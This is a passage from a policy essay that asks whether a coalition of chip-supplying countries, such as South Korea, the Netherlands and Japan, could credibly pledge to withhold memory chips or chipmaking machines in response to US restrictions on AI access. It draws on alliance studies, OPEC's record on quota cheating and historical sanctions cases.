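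The June order could have raised the same problem with the countries reversed. If Anthropic's dealings with SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, helped provoke the order, a pledge would have required the Dutch to consider stopping ASML's shipments partly because of those dealings. Still, the pledge would have been easier to keep in June because users in every country lost access, so each government had its own reason to respond. An order against only one country would test whether the others would act because of the pledge.

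### From armies to export licences

Alliance records can't simply transfer to trade, and some of the differences favour a supply pledge. Stopping shipments of memory kills nobody, and a government can resume them the following week, so the pledge should be easier to keep than a promise to fight. The likely members also have some of the traits associated with keeping promises. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their treaties between 1816 and 1944, though Nieman and Gibler's argument about peaceful surroundings weakens the finding on democracies.

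Leeds also found that allies often broke promises after their power or their way of making policy changed. A change of government might likewise lead a country to break a supply pledge. One such change affected South Korea's dispute with Japan over forced labour, and a new president who wanted better relations with Washington could drop a pledge just as readily.

Unlike an army, which belongs to the state, the goods in a supply cutoff belong to private companies. Samsung, SK hynix and ASML have shareholders, long-term contracts and lawyers, and they would start lobbying against a cutoff before the deadline. A government could give them less reason to resist by compensating them with taxpayers' money, but it could not easily compensate them for customers they lost permanently.

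Members could also cheat more easily than military allies can. Everyone notices when an ally sends no soldiers, but a trade ministry can quietly approve a few old contracts, delay refusals, or word the ban so that it doesn't cover next year's version of the product. The Dutch licences that let ASML keep shipping DUV machines to China in late 2023 show how much trade can continue under an official restriction. HBM would be especially hard to monitor, because customs figures might record a shipment to a packaging plant in Malaysia but not the American company that was the final customer. Members that suspected others of cheating would have an excuse to do the same.

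A cutoff must also last, because one that ends after two weeks achieves almost nothing. The war studies mostly record whether an ally joined, not how long it stayed. A member with a 95% chance of continuing each month has only a 74% chance of lasting six months. The war studies may therefore overstate how reliable an economic coalition would be, even if its members find it easier to start a cutoff than to join a war.

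The largest difference from military alliances is that survival is seldom at stake in a dispute over AI access. France went to war in 1914 because it feared facing Germany alone if Russia fell. South Korea would face no such danger if Dutch companies had to use an AI model that was three months out of date. Allies are therefore very unlikely to drag each other into conflict (chain-ganging), but they also lack the strongest reason allies have had for keeping costly promises. By Christensen and Snyder's logic, governments in that position pass the buck, with each preferring that the cutoff happen and the others bear the losses.

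## Would members free-ride, and what does OPEC's record show?

A government free-rides when it enjoys the benefit of a joint effort but leaves the costs to others. If a supply cutoff made Washington restore access for everybody, a country that had kept selling memory or chipmaking machines would regain access to the models too, and would have kept its customers. Every member can foresee this, and so can Washington, which will therefore lower its estimate of q, the chance that the cutoff happens.

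OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, is the best-known group of governments that agree to limit their exports. Its members have had quotas since 1982, so there are more than forty years of data on whether they complied.

### Why allies leave the costs to others

The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence in 1964, while Luxembourg, also a member of NATO, spent 1.7%. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that national self-interest was enough to explain the gap.

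Protection against a common enemy is a collective good, because every ally benefits from it whether or not it helped to pay. Each government therefore buys defence only until another unit would cost more than it is worth to its own country, ignoring its value to the others. The alliance ends up with too little defence, and the ally that values defence most pays more than its share. In Olson and Zeckhauser's hypothetical example, once Big Atlantis has bought all the defence it wants, its ally Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought alone, so it buys none.

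They tested this on NATO's fourteen members with armed forces and found a moderate correlation (0.49) between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence. Portugal, a striking exception, had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7%, probably largely because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Countries contribute more when the contribution also serves a purpose of their own. Members of a supply cutoff would have few such purposes. A government might want voters to see it standing up to Washington, but leaving memory chips unsold would serve no other purpose of its own.

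Olson and Zeckhauser also write that allies don't leave the burden to the largest in an all-out war, because each country spends what it can, however much the others spend. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. A dispute over AI models is very unlikely to create that kind of urgency.

Access is a collective good only if Washington restores it for everyone, as it did in June. If Washington licenses models country by country, members have a stronger incentive to free-ride than in NATO, because the country that kept selling would probably get its licence first.

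### A worked example

Suppose five countries have signed a pledge and Washington has cut off their access. Each values restored access at 10 units. Stopping exports would cost them 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 units respectively. The chance of regaining access is 60% if all five stop, and it falls by 20 percentage points for each country that keeps exporting. The table assumes that the countries with the lowest costs are the ones that stop.

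| Countries acting | Chance of success | Expected benefit to each country | Expected benefit to all five | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 6 | 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The five countries do best as a group if they all act, for a joint gain of 8, but each decides for itself. A country that joins raises the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 to it. Four of the five would have to give up more than 2 to join, so they stay out whatever the others do. The fifth would give up only 1, but it would achieve nothing alone, so it stays out too, and the only stable outcome is that nobody acts.

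A penalty for breaking the promise would help, but it would have to be large. The country that gives up the most by acting loses 8 and gains 2, so it will act only if the penalty for backing down is more than 6.

The pledge could instead bind its members only if all five act. Each country would then compare its full benefit of 6 with its cost, because staying out would end the whole effort. Three countries would gain, the one with a cost of 6 would break even, and the one with a cost of 8 would lose 2. If the others paid that country 2, all five would be willing to act.

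They are only just willing, though, because two of the five now merely break even. Washington could win over either with a very small offer, which would release the other four. The members could make the pact more stable by sharing the joint gain of 8 equally, leaving each 1.6 better off, but any offer above 1.6 would still break it. Washington could offer one country restored access, which is worth 10 to that country. The other four couldn't match that even if they gave up everything they stood to gain.

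If the pledge can survive one absence, the four countries with the lowest costs could go ahead without the fifth, since their joint benefit of 16 exceeds their costs of 14. The fifth would still have a 40% chance of restored access, worth 4, without cutting off any supplies. It would therefore hold out for a payment of 6 to join, instead of 2. Allowing one absence removes each member's veto but gives each a reason to stay out.

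The all-or-nothing version also depends on members noticing when one cheats. If the country with the highest cost secretly keeps selling while the other four withhold supply, it saves 8 and loses only 2.

### How OPEC's quotas work

Five oil producers founded OPEC in 1960, and twelve years ago it had twelve members. A quota limits how much crude oil each member may pump. If the members together pump less, the price should rise. A member that exceeds its quota can then sell more barrels at the higher price, so members face the same temptation as in the example. Ministers decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and they base quotas largely on how much each country can produce.

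OPEC has no real means of enforcing its quotas, and the Cato Institute (2023) describes cheating as frequent. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. All but two members exceeded their own quotas more than 80% of the time, and the nine main members exceeded theirs by 10% on average.

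A country that exceeds its quota by 10% can cancel nearly all of its promised cut. If it is able to pump 100 barrels, has a quota of 90 and pumps 99, it has delivered 1 barrel of the 10-barrel cut it promised.

Cheating doesn't by itself prove that the quotas failed, because ministers may set them low, expecting members to exceed them. Michael Levi raised this objection for the Council on Foreign Relations. Colgan accepts it, so he also checked whether quotas affected output at all. Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in the nine members' production. Countries also increased their output about as fast after joining OPEC as before. Levi doubts this second comparison because countries tend to join when their output is about to rise sharply, and he finds the evidence on quota changes more persuasive. Colgan then compared 42 oil producers over thirty years and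 found that members didn't use up their reserves significantly more slowly than other countries with similar reserves and investment risks. He concludes that OPEC fails to meet even the easy goals it sets.

OPEC's easy goals matter as much for a supply pledge as its cheating does. When each government can block an agreement, they tend to agree on what they would have done anyway. Ten countries might sign a pledge with such a narrow trigger, or such a short list of goods, that it would never require much sacrifice.

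Colgan also thinks OPEC's members benefit from the widespread belief in its power, even if it has little. They host more foreign ambassadors than similar countries outside the group, and their governments have no reason to correct the impression. A supply pledge could benefit from a similar belief, because q depends on what Washington thinks the members would do, not on what they would really do. But OPEC's reputation comes largely from the 1973 oil crisis, and a new pledge would have no such event behind it.

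### Saudi Arabia and the price wars

Other researchers think oil producers do hold back supply. *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) examines world oil production from 1970 to 2014. Without market power, producers would generally extract the cheapest oil first. Instead, companies worked expensive fields elsewhere while cheaper OPEC oil stayed underground. The paper estimates the resulting waste at between $105 billion and $163 billion.

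This suggests that some OPEC members do restrain their output, though perhaps only one or two. Colgan himself accepts that Saudi Arabia probably has some market power of its own. Zeckhauser later cited OPEC as an example of the theory he developed with Olson, because Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to keep the price high for everyone. Many smaller members made almost no cuts. The Cato Institute calculates that Venezuela used 99.9% of its capacity between 2003 and 2022, and that small producers such as Gabon and Equatorial Guinea also pumped nearly all they could.

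Saudi Arabia has sometimes stopped tolerating other members' overproduction. In the early 1980s it kept cutting its own output to hold up the price while other members exceeded their quotas. Its production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. Then it raised production sharply. The price fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10 by the middle of 1986, and that December the members agreed on new quotas.

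The price war that began in 2014 was aimed mainly at American shale oil companies, which were outside OPEC and had been growing fast. Saudi Arabia refused to cut output as prices slid, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $115 in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. Many shale companies survived. OPEC then turned to Russia and other producers for help, and in late 2016 they formed the larger group known as OPEC+.

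Russia caused the next break in March 2020, when it rejected a Saudi proposal for deeper cuts as the pandemic reduced demand for oil. Saudi Arabia then offered customers large discounts and raised its output, and Brent lost about a quarter of its value in a day. Five weeks later OPEC+ agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of the world's supply, and its members carried out most of the cut. This episode, which came after Colgan's data end, is the best evidence against extending his conclusion to OPEC+. The evidence is imperfect because storage tanks were filling up and some producers would have had to stop pumping anyway.

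Price wars are expensive for the country that starts them, but they may be worth it. In *The Incentive to Cheat*, Griffin and Xiong estimated what different strategies would earn OPEC's members and concluded that Saudi Arabia always does best by punishing cheats. They also found that cheating is less tempting than it looks, because oil is finite. A country that obeys its quota can sell the oil it holds back at a later date.

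### Compliance and departures since 2024

OPEC+ has lately kept closer to its targets than OPEC did in Colgan's period. Eight members made extra voluntary cuts, and six of those exceeded their targets by a combined average of 252,000 barrels a day between January 2024 and July 2025, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025). Figures in Middle East Online's *OPEC+ agrees to keep oil output unchanged* imply that the eight were holding back about 4 million barrels a day before they began raising output in April 2025. By this rough comparison, cheating undid only about 6% of the cuts. Some of the remaining cuts may not have been restraint, since some countries couldn't have pumped as much as their baselines assumed.

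A member that exceeds its target is supposed to make up for it by pumping less later. In September 2025 the six promised to stay about 434,000 barrels a day below their combined targets until June 2026, with most of the reduction coming in 2026. Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* lists the new schedules that four countries then submitted. Their promised reductions rose from 267,000 barrels a day in December to about 830,000 by May.

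Some members kept their promises better than others. In November 2025, Argus Media reported that Iraq was making the cuts it had promised, while Kazakhstan had yet to make its own and was pumping 170,000 barrels a day above its target. Much of the extra oil came from Tengiz, a field run by a consortium led by the American company Chevron, and the Kazakh government has argued that it can't simply order its foreign partners to produce less. South Korea would have the advantage of dealing with domestic companies, but Samsung and SK hynix would surely make a similar argument.

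The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, interrupted this test of the compensation plans. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept Gulf producers from exporting as much as their quotas allowed. On 1 November seven OPEC+ countries repeated their commitment to "full conformity", but their statement doesn't mention compensation (full text in Lee, 2026, *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels*).

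By then, the United Arab Emirates had left OPEC and OPEC+. It announced its departure on 28 April and was out on 1 May, after almost sixty years. National Center for Energy Analytics' *After UAE Departure, What’s Next for OPEC?* lists Angola, Ecuador, Qatar and Indonesia among the countries that had left before, but none produced nearly as much. Without the UAE, OPEC+ would have had about 42% of the world's crude production in 2025 instead of 46%, according to EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026).

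The UAE had spent heavily on new wells and wanted to use them. *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?* (Connelly, 2026) reports that the UAE's national oil company claimed a capacity of 4.85 million barrels a day, while the country's quota for May was just under 3.5 million. Connelly calculates that the UAE used only 66% of its capacity in 2025, compared with 77% for Saudi Arabia, and that no other member had to leave as large a share idle. These figures suggest that the UAE left because it was carrying too much of the burden. But the EIA, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, puts the UAE's capacity at only 4.2 million barrels a day, and on its figures the UAE and Saudi Arabia both used about 80%. Members of a group that shares a burden according to capacity will argue about how much capacity each one has, and members of a supply pledge would have the same trouble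 agreeing on what a lost sale of HBM had cost.

Leaving OPEC does not seem to have harmed the UAE. In September it pumped 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota would have allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), though the national oil company disputes the data. One analyst quoted in the article credits the departure, while another thinks the UAE did well mainly because it risked restarting exports sooner than its neighbours.

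Just before the UAE left, The National (2026) quoted Abhi Rajendran of Rice University asking, "What's stopping some of the other members?" None of the seven countries that now lead OPEC+ had followed the UAE by the end of November. In August, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) described the group as surprisingly capable of acting. But the war has made it easy for members to stay united. Connelly calls the production increases the group announced in the spring symbolic, because the Gulf countries due to supply most of the oil couldn't ship it.

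The harder decision is how to divide production in 2027. OPEC+ commissioned outside assessments of what each member can pump, which will help set the new quotas. *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* (Kemelova, 2026) mentions disagreements over these assessments, though Kazakhstan denies that it is unhappy with its own. Iraq is negotiating for a higher limit, according to *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (Associated Press, 2026). The seven met on 29 November and announced no targets for 2027.

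### Oil and chips

OPEC's members have a much stronger reason to cooperate than the members of a supply pledge would have. If they cut output by 5% and the price rises by 20%, their revenue goes up by 14%. A supply cutoff brings in no revenue from the customers it excludes, and any reward for its members would come as access to AI models. OPEC governments often failed to cut output even when doing so would have made them richer, which is a discouraging precedent for a pledge whose members would lose money by complying.

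The loss is also more permanent. Oil left in the ground keeps much of its value, which is why Griffin and Xiong think the temptation to cheat is limited. A memory factory idle for a month permanently loses that month's production, and HBM left in a warehouse soon falls behind the newest generation. South Korea could avoid part of this loss by making ordinary memory instead, but ASML has no comparable second product.

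In one important respect, cheating would damage a supply cutoff less than it damages OPEC. OPEC's members sell the same good, so an extra Kazakh barrel replaces one that Saudi Arabia has held back. Members of a supply pledge would sell different inputs. If South Korea stops selling HBM, American companies can't replace it with Dutch machines or Japanese photoresist, so one determined country may be enough even if the others keep selling.

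The five-country example changes a good deal if the country with the highest cost holds an input that gives the full 60% chance of success by itself. That country still won't act unaided, because its cost of 8 exceeds its benefit of 6. But the other four would gain 24 between them without giving up any sales, and they need to pay it only slightly more than 2. They could even match a private offer from Washington to restore access for that country alone. The offer would be worth 10 to it, so to cover that and its shortfall of 2, the others would have to pay it 12, half of what they stand to gain. When all five had to act, their whole joint gain was too small to match such an offer.

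But one country would then bear all the lost sales and probably most of the American retaliation, while the others owed it money. Each of them would be tempted to pay late or let the others pay, which is another form of free-riding. South Korea, the most likely candidate for this role, would have good reason to ask for the money in advance.

Small leaks would not weaken a cutoff much. In the earlier estimate, an HBM cutoff left the United States 33% short of computing power after a year, with Micron still supplying its customers. If South Korean firms let through 6% of what they had promised to withhold, roughly the recent rate in OPEC+, the shortfall would be 31%. A coalition could tolerate that, unless other members used the leaks as an excuse to abandon the cutoff.

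A supply coalition also lacks anything like Saudi Arabia's way of punishing cheats, which is to flood the market so that everyone's revenue falls. If South Korea responded to Dutch cheating by selling HBM to American companies again, it would end the cutoff. The Netherlands and Japan could punish South Korea directly, since Samsung and SK hynix need Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist. But that would turn a dispute with Washington into a dispute among the members, and South Korea has no equally strong way to punish the other two.

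Saudi Arabia's record gives the coalition some reason to hope that American retaliation would be limited. In October 2022, weeks before the American midterm elections, OPEC+ announced a cut of 2 million barrels a day against Washington's wishes. According to the Cato Institute, members of Congress introduced bills to end arms sales to Saudi Arabia and to allow lawsuits against OPEC for price fixing, and the Biden administration promised consequences. Very little came of these threats, even though Saudi Arabia depends on American weapons. But the Saudis could claim that their cut was purely economic, and the coalition could not claim that about a cutoff whose declared purpose is to force Washington to change a policy.

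The UAE left OPEC three days after announcing its departure. The example pledge allows thirty days between an American order and the start of the cutoff, so a member that could leave as quickly could be out nearly four weeks before it had to refuse any shipments.

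## Have countries cut off supplies or retaliated together before?

Unlike OPEC, members of a supply pledge would withhold goods to make another government change its policy, so their cutoff would be a form of economic sanction. Governments have often imposed sanctions together, usually led by the United States. Three of the four cases below are joint cutoffs. In the fourth, several likely members of a pledge faced the same American pressure but did not act together.

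| Case | Promise made beforehand | What the coalition withheld | Who stayed out or broke ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | A treaty duty to cut all trade | Arms, loans and some raw materials, but not oil | Austria, Hungary and Albania; Germany and the United States were not members | Italy conquered Ethiopia |
| Arab oil embargo, 1973–74 | Warnings, but no agreed trigger | Crude oil | Iraq refused to cut output; oil companies rerouted supplies | Some diplomatic gains, but Israel kept most of the land in dispute |
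| Russia, since 2022 | A warning of severe costs | Chips, aircraft parts and other technology | China, Turkey and others kept trading | The coalition held, but Russia fought on |
| US tariffs, 2025 | None | Nothing | Britain, Japan, the EU and South Korea each settled alone | Most of their exports still faced tariffs of 10% or 15% |

### Italy, 1935–36

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had the firmest advance commitment of the four. Under Article 16 of its Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of the rules counted as having attacked all the others. The others promised "immediately to subject it to the severance of all trade or financial relations", according to the text quoted in an October 1935 newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

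Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Eight days later, 50 of the 54 League of Nations members present endorsed a finding that Italy had broken the Covenant, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. Their sanctions, which began on 18 November, were much narrower than a full trade cutoff. They banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying Italian goods, and withheld a list of materials that included rubber and tin, according to Together We Learn's *League of Nations Sanctions*.

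Most members did carry out the shorter list. By the end of January, 50 governments had put the arms ban into force, 47 the ban on exporting materials and 44 the ban on Italian goods, according to a League report printed in the Canadian government's *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936). Tangier applied none of the measures, and Argentina's parliament had yet to vote on the import ban. Still, OPEC has rarely come near that level of compliance.

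But the list left out oil, which Italy's army and navy could not do without. League members controlled most of the world's rubber and tin, but the United States, which had never joined, produced more than half of the world's oil. Canada's delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal and steel, and in November the sanctions committee agreed in principle to do so once a ban could be made effective. The Swiss delegate assured his colleagues that this was only "a contingent statement". Canada's government disowned Riddell's proposal within a month.

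In February 1936, the League of Nations' experts reported that an oil embargo against Italy would become effective in about three and a half months if the United States limited its oil sales to their normal level. Britain and France never pushed the embargo through, partly because they feared Mussolini would respond with war. The previous December, their foreign ministers had drafted a secret plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, and both lost their posts after it leaked. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May, and the League dropped its sanctions in July.

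Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Ristuccia (1997), in *1935 sanctions against Italy*, concludes that an oil embargo by the League of Nations alone would have failed, because the outcome depended on what the United States did. The journal version (2006) adds that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that also covered oil residues.

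League members mostly kept the promises they made in 1935, but they had chosen to leave out the decisive good. Countries would be tempted to do the same if they signed a supply pledge before agreeing on the list of goods. South Korea, for example, might offer to withhold older memory chips and put off a decision on HBM until its partners had shown that they were serious.

### The Arab oil embargo

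During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Arab oil producers agreed to cut their output by 5% a month until Israel left the territory it had occupied in 1967. After President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel, they also stopped all shipments to the United States. They soon cut off the Netherlands too, which they considered too friendly to Israel.

The production cuts hurt every importer, and Gulf producers raised their official price from about $3 a barrel to more than $11 by January. The embargo on particular countries was much less effective. Exxon, Shell, BP and a few other companies controlled most of the tankers and contracts. They sent Arab oil to countries not under embargo and diverted oil from elsewhere to the Americans and the Dutch, which spread the shortage fairly evenly. Britain's prime minister, Edward Heath, asked BP and Shell to put British customers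 first. Both refused, although his government owned nearly half of BP.

The Arab oil producers made some political gains. The European Community and Japan issued statements more sympathetic to the Palestinians, and Washington worked hard to get Israel to pull its troops back from the Suez Canal. But when most producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967. That November, the United States and other importers set up the International Energy Agency, whose members must keep emergency stocks, so a second embargo would have hurt them less.

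Companies would find HBM harder to reroute than crude oil. A refinery can often replace Saudi oil with Nigerian oil, but Nvidia's only alternative to the two South Korean suppliers is Micron. But the Arab governments earned far more from the oil they still sold, which helped them stay united for five months.

### Export bans on Russia

In December 2021 the G7 governments warned Russia of "massive consequences and severe cost" if it attacked Ukraine. Russia still invaded in February 2022. Nearly forty economies, including the EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Canada, then joined the United States in banning exports of advanced chips, aircraft parts and much other technology. The EU must renew its main economic sanctions every six months by unanimous vote, and it kept doing so despite Hungary's repeated veto threats.

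The joint cutoff of Russia is the best evidence that the likely members of a supply pledge can withhold technology together for years. But it cost them unusually little, because Russia bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips before it invaded Ukraine, according to the American chip industry association. American AI companies, by contrast, are among SK hynix's and Samsung's best customers.

Washington also gave other governments a strong reason to join by applying its foreign direct product rule to exports to Russia and exempting countries that adopted similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it quickly tightened its controls and got its exemption in early March. In a dispute over access to frontier AI, Washington would be using that rule against the coalition.

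The bans made chips scarcer and more expensive in Russia, though much of the trade recovered through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia had not withdrawn from Ukraine by the end of 2025.

### Four separate tariff deals

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of 20% on the EU, 24% on Japan, 25% on South Korea and 10% on Britain. Days earlier, a social media account linked to Chinese state television had reported that China, Japan and South Korea would respond jointly to American tariffs. The South Korean government called the report exaggerated.

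Britain settled first, in May, and kept the 10% rate. Japan reached a deal on 22 July, the EU on 27 July and South Korea on 30 July, all at 15% for most goods and just before Trump's deadline of 1 August. The EU had prepared a retaliation list but did not use it. Japan's deal put particular pressure on South Korea, because it cut the tariff on Japanese cars to 15% while competing South Korean cars still faced 25%.

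These governments had never agreed to act together, so the episode only shows what they do without a pledge. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion. Much of this will be loans and guarantees, but the total is nearly twice what Leicht estimates it would cost middle powers to build their own frontier model.

### Why more countries can mean fewer concessions

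Much of the research on sanctions uses the cases collected in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), whose latest edition covers 174 episodes. Lisa Martin used an earlier edition in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) and found that other countries are more likely to join a sanctions campaign when the leading country shows it is serious by accepting high costs itself, and when an international institution backs the campaign.

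One of Martin's cases is the Falklands War of 1982, when the European Community banned imports from Argentina for a month at Britain's request. Italy and Ireland dropped out when the ban came up for renewal. The others stayed, and Martin attributes much of their cooperation to bargaining within the Community, where Britain could offer budget concessions in return.

Sanctions can fail even when other countries join them. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) examined 110 cases from 1914 to 1990. The leading country acted alone in 61 of them and had significant help in only ten. With significant help, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.6% of its national product, compared with about 1% when the leading country acted alone. Yet earlier studies had found that cooperation made no difference to the outcome or made success less likely.

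Drezner tested three explanations. The first was that countries seek help mainly in disputes where the target is determined not to yield. The second was that coalitions make rigid demands because their members can't agree on a compromise. He found little support for either. The data better fitted the third, that governments join and then back out, so the target waits for the coalition to fall apart.

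The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how quickly a joint cutoff can fail. Eight days after President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of the embargo. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina broke its promise. Australia and Canada then began selling more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan ended the embargo in 1981.

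Drezner found that coalitions did better when an international organisation supported them. Such an organisation can pay wavering members, reassure each government that the others are staying, and give ministers a reason to refuse companies that want to resume trade. On his model's scale, where higher scores mean larger concessions, his estimates imply a score of about −0.6 for one country acting alone, −2.4 for a large coalition without an organisation and −0.1 for a large coalition with one, other things equal.

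The small advantage of organised coalitions over single countries may not be real, because only 24 cases involved an organisation and the estimates are imprecise. The evidence against improvised coalitions is stronger. Drezner also found that smuggling by private companies mattered much less than governments openly changing sides. An HBM cutoff could likewise survive small leaks but not South Korea's departure.

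Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, reached a more favourable result with a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which covers 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 and includes threats that governments never carried out. Joint sanctions succeeded more often than sanctions by one country. A coalition does well with one demand, but with several it needs an institution to stop the target from dividing its members. This is another argument for a pledge that demands only restored access.

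The two studies disagree about coalitions in general, but both find that institutions help. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) later tested many possible causes of success and found that institutions and severe costs to the target were the most consistent predictors. Withholding South Korean HBM could impose severe costs, but no institution backs the proposals for a pledge.

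### Why threats succeed more often

Studies of imposed sanctions, like the war records of alliances, leave out the cases where a threat was enough. Suppose governments threaten sanctions in 100 disputes and 40 targets give in at once. The other 60 have decided they can withstand sanctions, so only 15 of them give in after sanctions are imposed. A study of imposed sanctions would find a 25% success rate, even though the governments got their way in 55 of the 100 disputes.

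The League of Nations' record shows the same pattern. According to History News Network, the League stopped a Yugoslav advance into Albania in 1921 by threatening a blockade, and a similar warning ended a Greek border war with Bulgaria in 1925. By 1935 Italy was strong enough to defy the League, which is now remembered more for that failure than for its earlier successes.

This helps the case for a pledge, since its members hope never to carry it out. But threats have this advantage only when the target believes them, and governments may also choose to threaten targets they expect to yield. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, review three centuries and find economic pressure ineffective without military power behind it. Yugoslavia and Greece had to consider the British and French navies, whereas the United States would not have to fear military force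 from the Netherlands and South Korea.

### Plans for collective deterrence

Western analysts proposed something close to a supply pledge, aimed at China, before anyone applied the idea to AI. In their *Memo on an 'Economic Article 5' to counter authoritarian coercion* (2022), Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, suggested that democracies treat economic coercion of one as coercion of all. A targeted country would call on the others, who would consult and then retaliate in proportion. They would also offer credit and new markets to companies that had lost sales.

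Rasmussen and Daalder had Lithuania in mind. In 2021 it let Taiwan open an office under its own name, and China blocked Lithuanian exports and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Direct sales to China were only 0.7% of Lithuania's exports, or 3.2% counting parts that reached China inside other countries' products. The EU, the United States and Taiwan offered loans and credit, and the EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization, but nobody retaliated against China.

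The memo concedes that the solidarity it depends on "does not currently exist", and that democracies might even profit by taking over a victim's trade. It argues that China's behaviour and Russia's invasion of Ukraine will bring the democracies together. In its account of a crisis, Beijing threatens every member and then backs down, but this assumes that the members hold firm, which is in doubt.

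Victor Cha, a Georgetown professor and former White House official, calls his version "collective resilience". In his testimony to Congress, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, Cha (2023) listed goods for which China relied on particular countries for more than 70% of its imports. The G7 countries and Australia sold it 395 such goods in 2022, worth $37 billion. They included Japanese silver powder for solar panels, American grass seed for football pitches, and French brandy.

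The goods on Cha's list make up a little over 1% of China's imports, and China could do without some of them, such as brandy. About 31% of the listed imports came from the United States and another 28% from Australia. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would provide far more concentrated leverage, since South Korea's annual sales of it are worth considerably more than everything on the list.

China has also been reducing its exposure. According to the National Security Policy Center (2026), the United States, the EU and Japan supplied 73% of the value of the goods China depended on in 2001, and 35% in 2022. The United States could likewise use the years after a pledge to build up Micron.

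Cha expects free-riding and accepts that small states would fear being singled out, so he would start with the G7 and Australia, which are harder to bully. He has also suggested a fund to compensate members for their losses. Drezner doubted in his newsletter that this would be enough. He distrusts any plan that relies on "political will", and he expected Beijing to test the coalition at least once, so its members could not count on deterring Beijing without losses.

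Saori Katada, a specialist in Japanese trade policy, objects to the whole approach. In *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It*, Katada (2026) points out that most Asian economies don't want to name China as an enemy, and that China rarely announces its coercion, which makes a trigger hard to define. She adds that companies are less loyal than soldiers and will find ways around a ban. She also fears an arms race in trade weapons that would break up the world economy. She would rather countries diversify their suppliers, as Japan did after China restricted rare earths in 2010. Japan cut its reliance on Chinese supplies from over 90% to between 50% and 60% in four years.

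The G7 adopted a mild version of the idea. In May 2023, ten days after Cha's testimony, its leaders launched a Coordination Platform on Economic Coercion and said that attempts at coercion should "fail and face consequences". They promised to share information and coordinate their responses where appropriate, but didn't specify what would trigger a joint response or which goods it would involve. Katada considers Pax Silica a later result of the same thinking.

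### When the target is the United States

These plans assume Washington would be on the members' side. The economic Article 5 covers only coercion by autocracies, so the June 2026 order would not have triggered it. The G7 platform could hardly organise resistance to one of the G7's own members. Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, which introduces Cha's 2026 book of the same name, describes both the United States and China as using trade to coerce, but the remedy is aimed at China.

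A coalition without the United States would lack the country that usually pays the most and makes the others comply. The United States led more than half of the sanctions in Drezner's data. None of the likely members of a supply pledge has shown that it would take over this role.

More encouragingly for the members, Drezner also found that targets conceded more to countries with which they had been on good terms, presumably because they worried less that a concession would weaken them in a later conflict. But this advantage disappeared when the target responded by turning away from the country imposing the sanctions. A short cutoff with one clear demand might not push the target away, but threatening to supply China with the best chipmaking machines, as Davidson proposes, probably would.

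Allies have also made Washington back down. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, even after Washington blacklisted some of the companies. Reagan lifted the ban in November, in return for little more than a promise to study tighter rules on trade with the Soviet bloc.

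President Bush lifted his steel tariffs under pressure in 2003. The EU, Japan, South Korea and five other governments had successfully challenged them at the World Trade Organization, and the EU was days away from imposing its own tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods. American companies that used steel also wanted Bush's tariffs lifted. This is the closest precedent for a successful pledge, because several allies had a single demand, a fixed date and support inside the United States.

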